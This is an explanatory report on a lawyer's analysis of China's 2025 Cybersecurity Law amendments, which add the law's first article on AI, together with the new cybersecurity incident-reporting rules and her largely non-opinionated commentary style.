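Luo covered the amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law in Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI*, with contributions from Mingxin Liu. The legislature passed the amendments on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). CircleID's *China Tightens Cybersecurity Rules to Curb AI and Infrastructure Threats* dates Covington's analysis to October 2025, which would place it within three days of the vote.

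In a new article, the CSL refers explicitly to AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to strengthening ethical norms and safety oversight. Luo read it as a statement of strategic intent with no mechanism for carrying it out, and expected more specific regulations or standards to follow.

Other amendments affect companies more immediately. The CSL now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's network security, not only harm to critical infrastructure, and the authorities can freeze assets in serious cases. The most serious violations can bring fines of RMB 10 million for a company and RMB 1 million for an individual.

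Luo also explained separate rules, in force since 1 November 2025, on reporting cybersecurity incidents. An operator has four hours to report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of a million people's data or a direct loss of more than RMB 5 million. She called the rules a "welcome step" towards clarity and noted that they appear to exclude breaches abroad, even when the victims are in China.

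Her reading of the AI article has held up. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* agrees that the article creates no detailed duties, though it gives later AI rules a basis in statute. More specific rules have followed, including trial measures on the ethical review of AI in April 2026. That summer, Barbara Li reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* on new rules for AI services that imitate people. Some of these rules might have been introduced without the amendment. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 include a comprehensive AI law, but no official draft has appeared.

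### Explanation and opinion

Luo and her co-authors explain rules to the companies that have to follow them. In the six AI posts, they do not argue for any change in how China regulates AI, and they do not discuss severe risks such as people losing control of advanced AI systems. The closest they come to discussing such risks is a short account, in the March 2025 post, of draft guidelines on responding to AI security incidents such as data breaches and cyberattacks.

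The contrast is clearest in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum on the April 2023 draft. Helen Toner of Georgetown University predicted that the training data requirements would make it hard for Chinese developers to keep pace with foreign competitors. Sheehan compared regulating one application at a time to whack-a-mole, but credited the CAC with building tools it could reuse. Luo and Dan listed requirements that "could raise practical challenges" and questions the draft left open, but did not judge whether the policy was wise. Their restraint is typical of practising lawyers, whose clients need a reliable account of the rules and may have to deal with the regulator themselves. Kaiser Kuo, who hosted the podcast with Schaefer and Daum, recommended the forum to listeners and called Luo a "go-to lawyer in Beijing".

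The opinions Luo does offer in her posts mostly concern the clarity and coordination of regulation. For instance, a 2021 Inside Privacy series on rules for particular industries warned that Chinese regulators had not fully coordinated their work and that companies would face a "complex web" of requirements even after the DSL and the PIPL were final.

She has also taken part in AI panels at IAPP conferences. In 2023 she moderated a discussion between academics and practitioners on ethical AI, and in 2024 she moderated another on the adoption and regulation of generative AI in the Asia-Pacific region. Later in 2024 she spoke on a panel about the terms of service for AI products, including who is liable when something goes wrong. The IAPP lists the panel titles and her roles but not what she said.

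Luo has published less often on the Inside Privacy blog since 2023. Her page there lists seven posts from 2023, one from 2024 and three from 2025. As of July 2026, it listed none from 2026, although China had issued several new AI rules by then.
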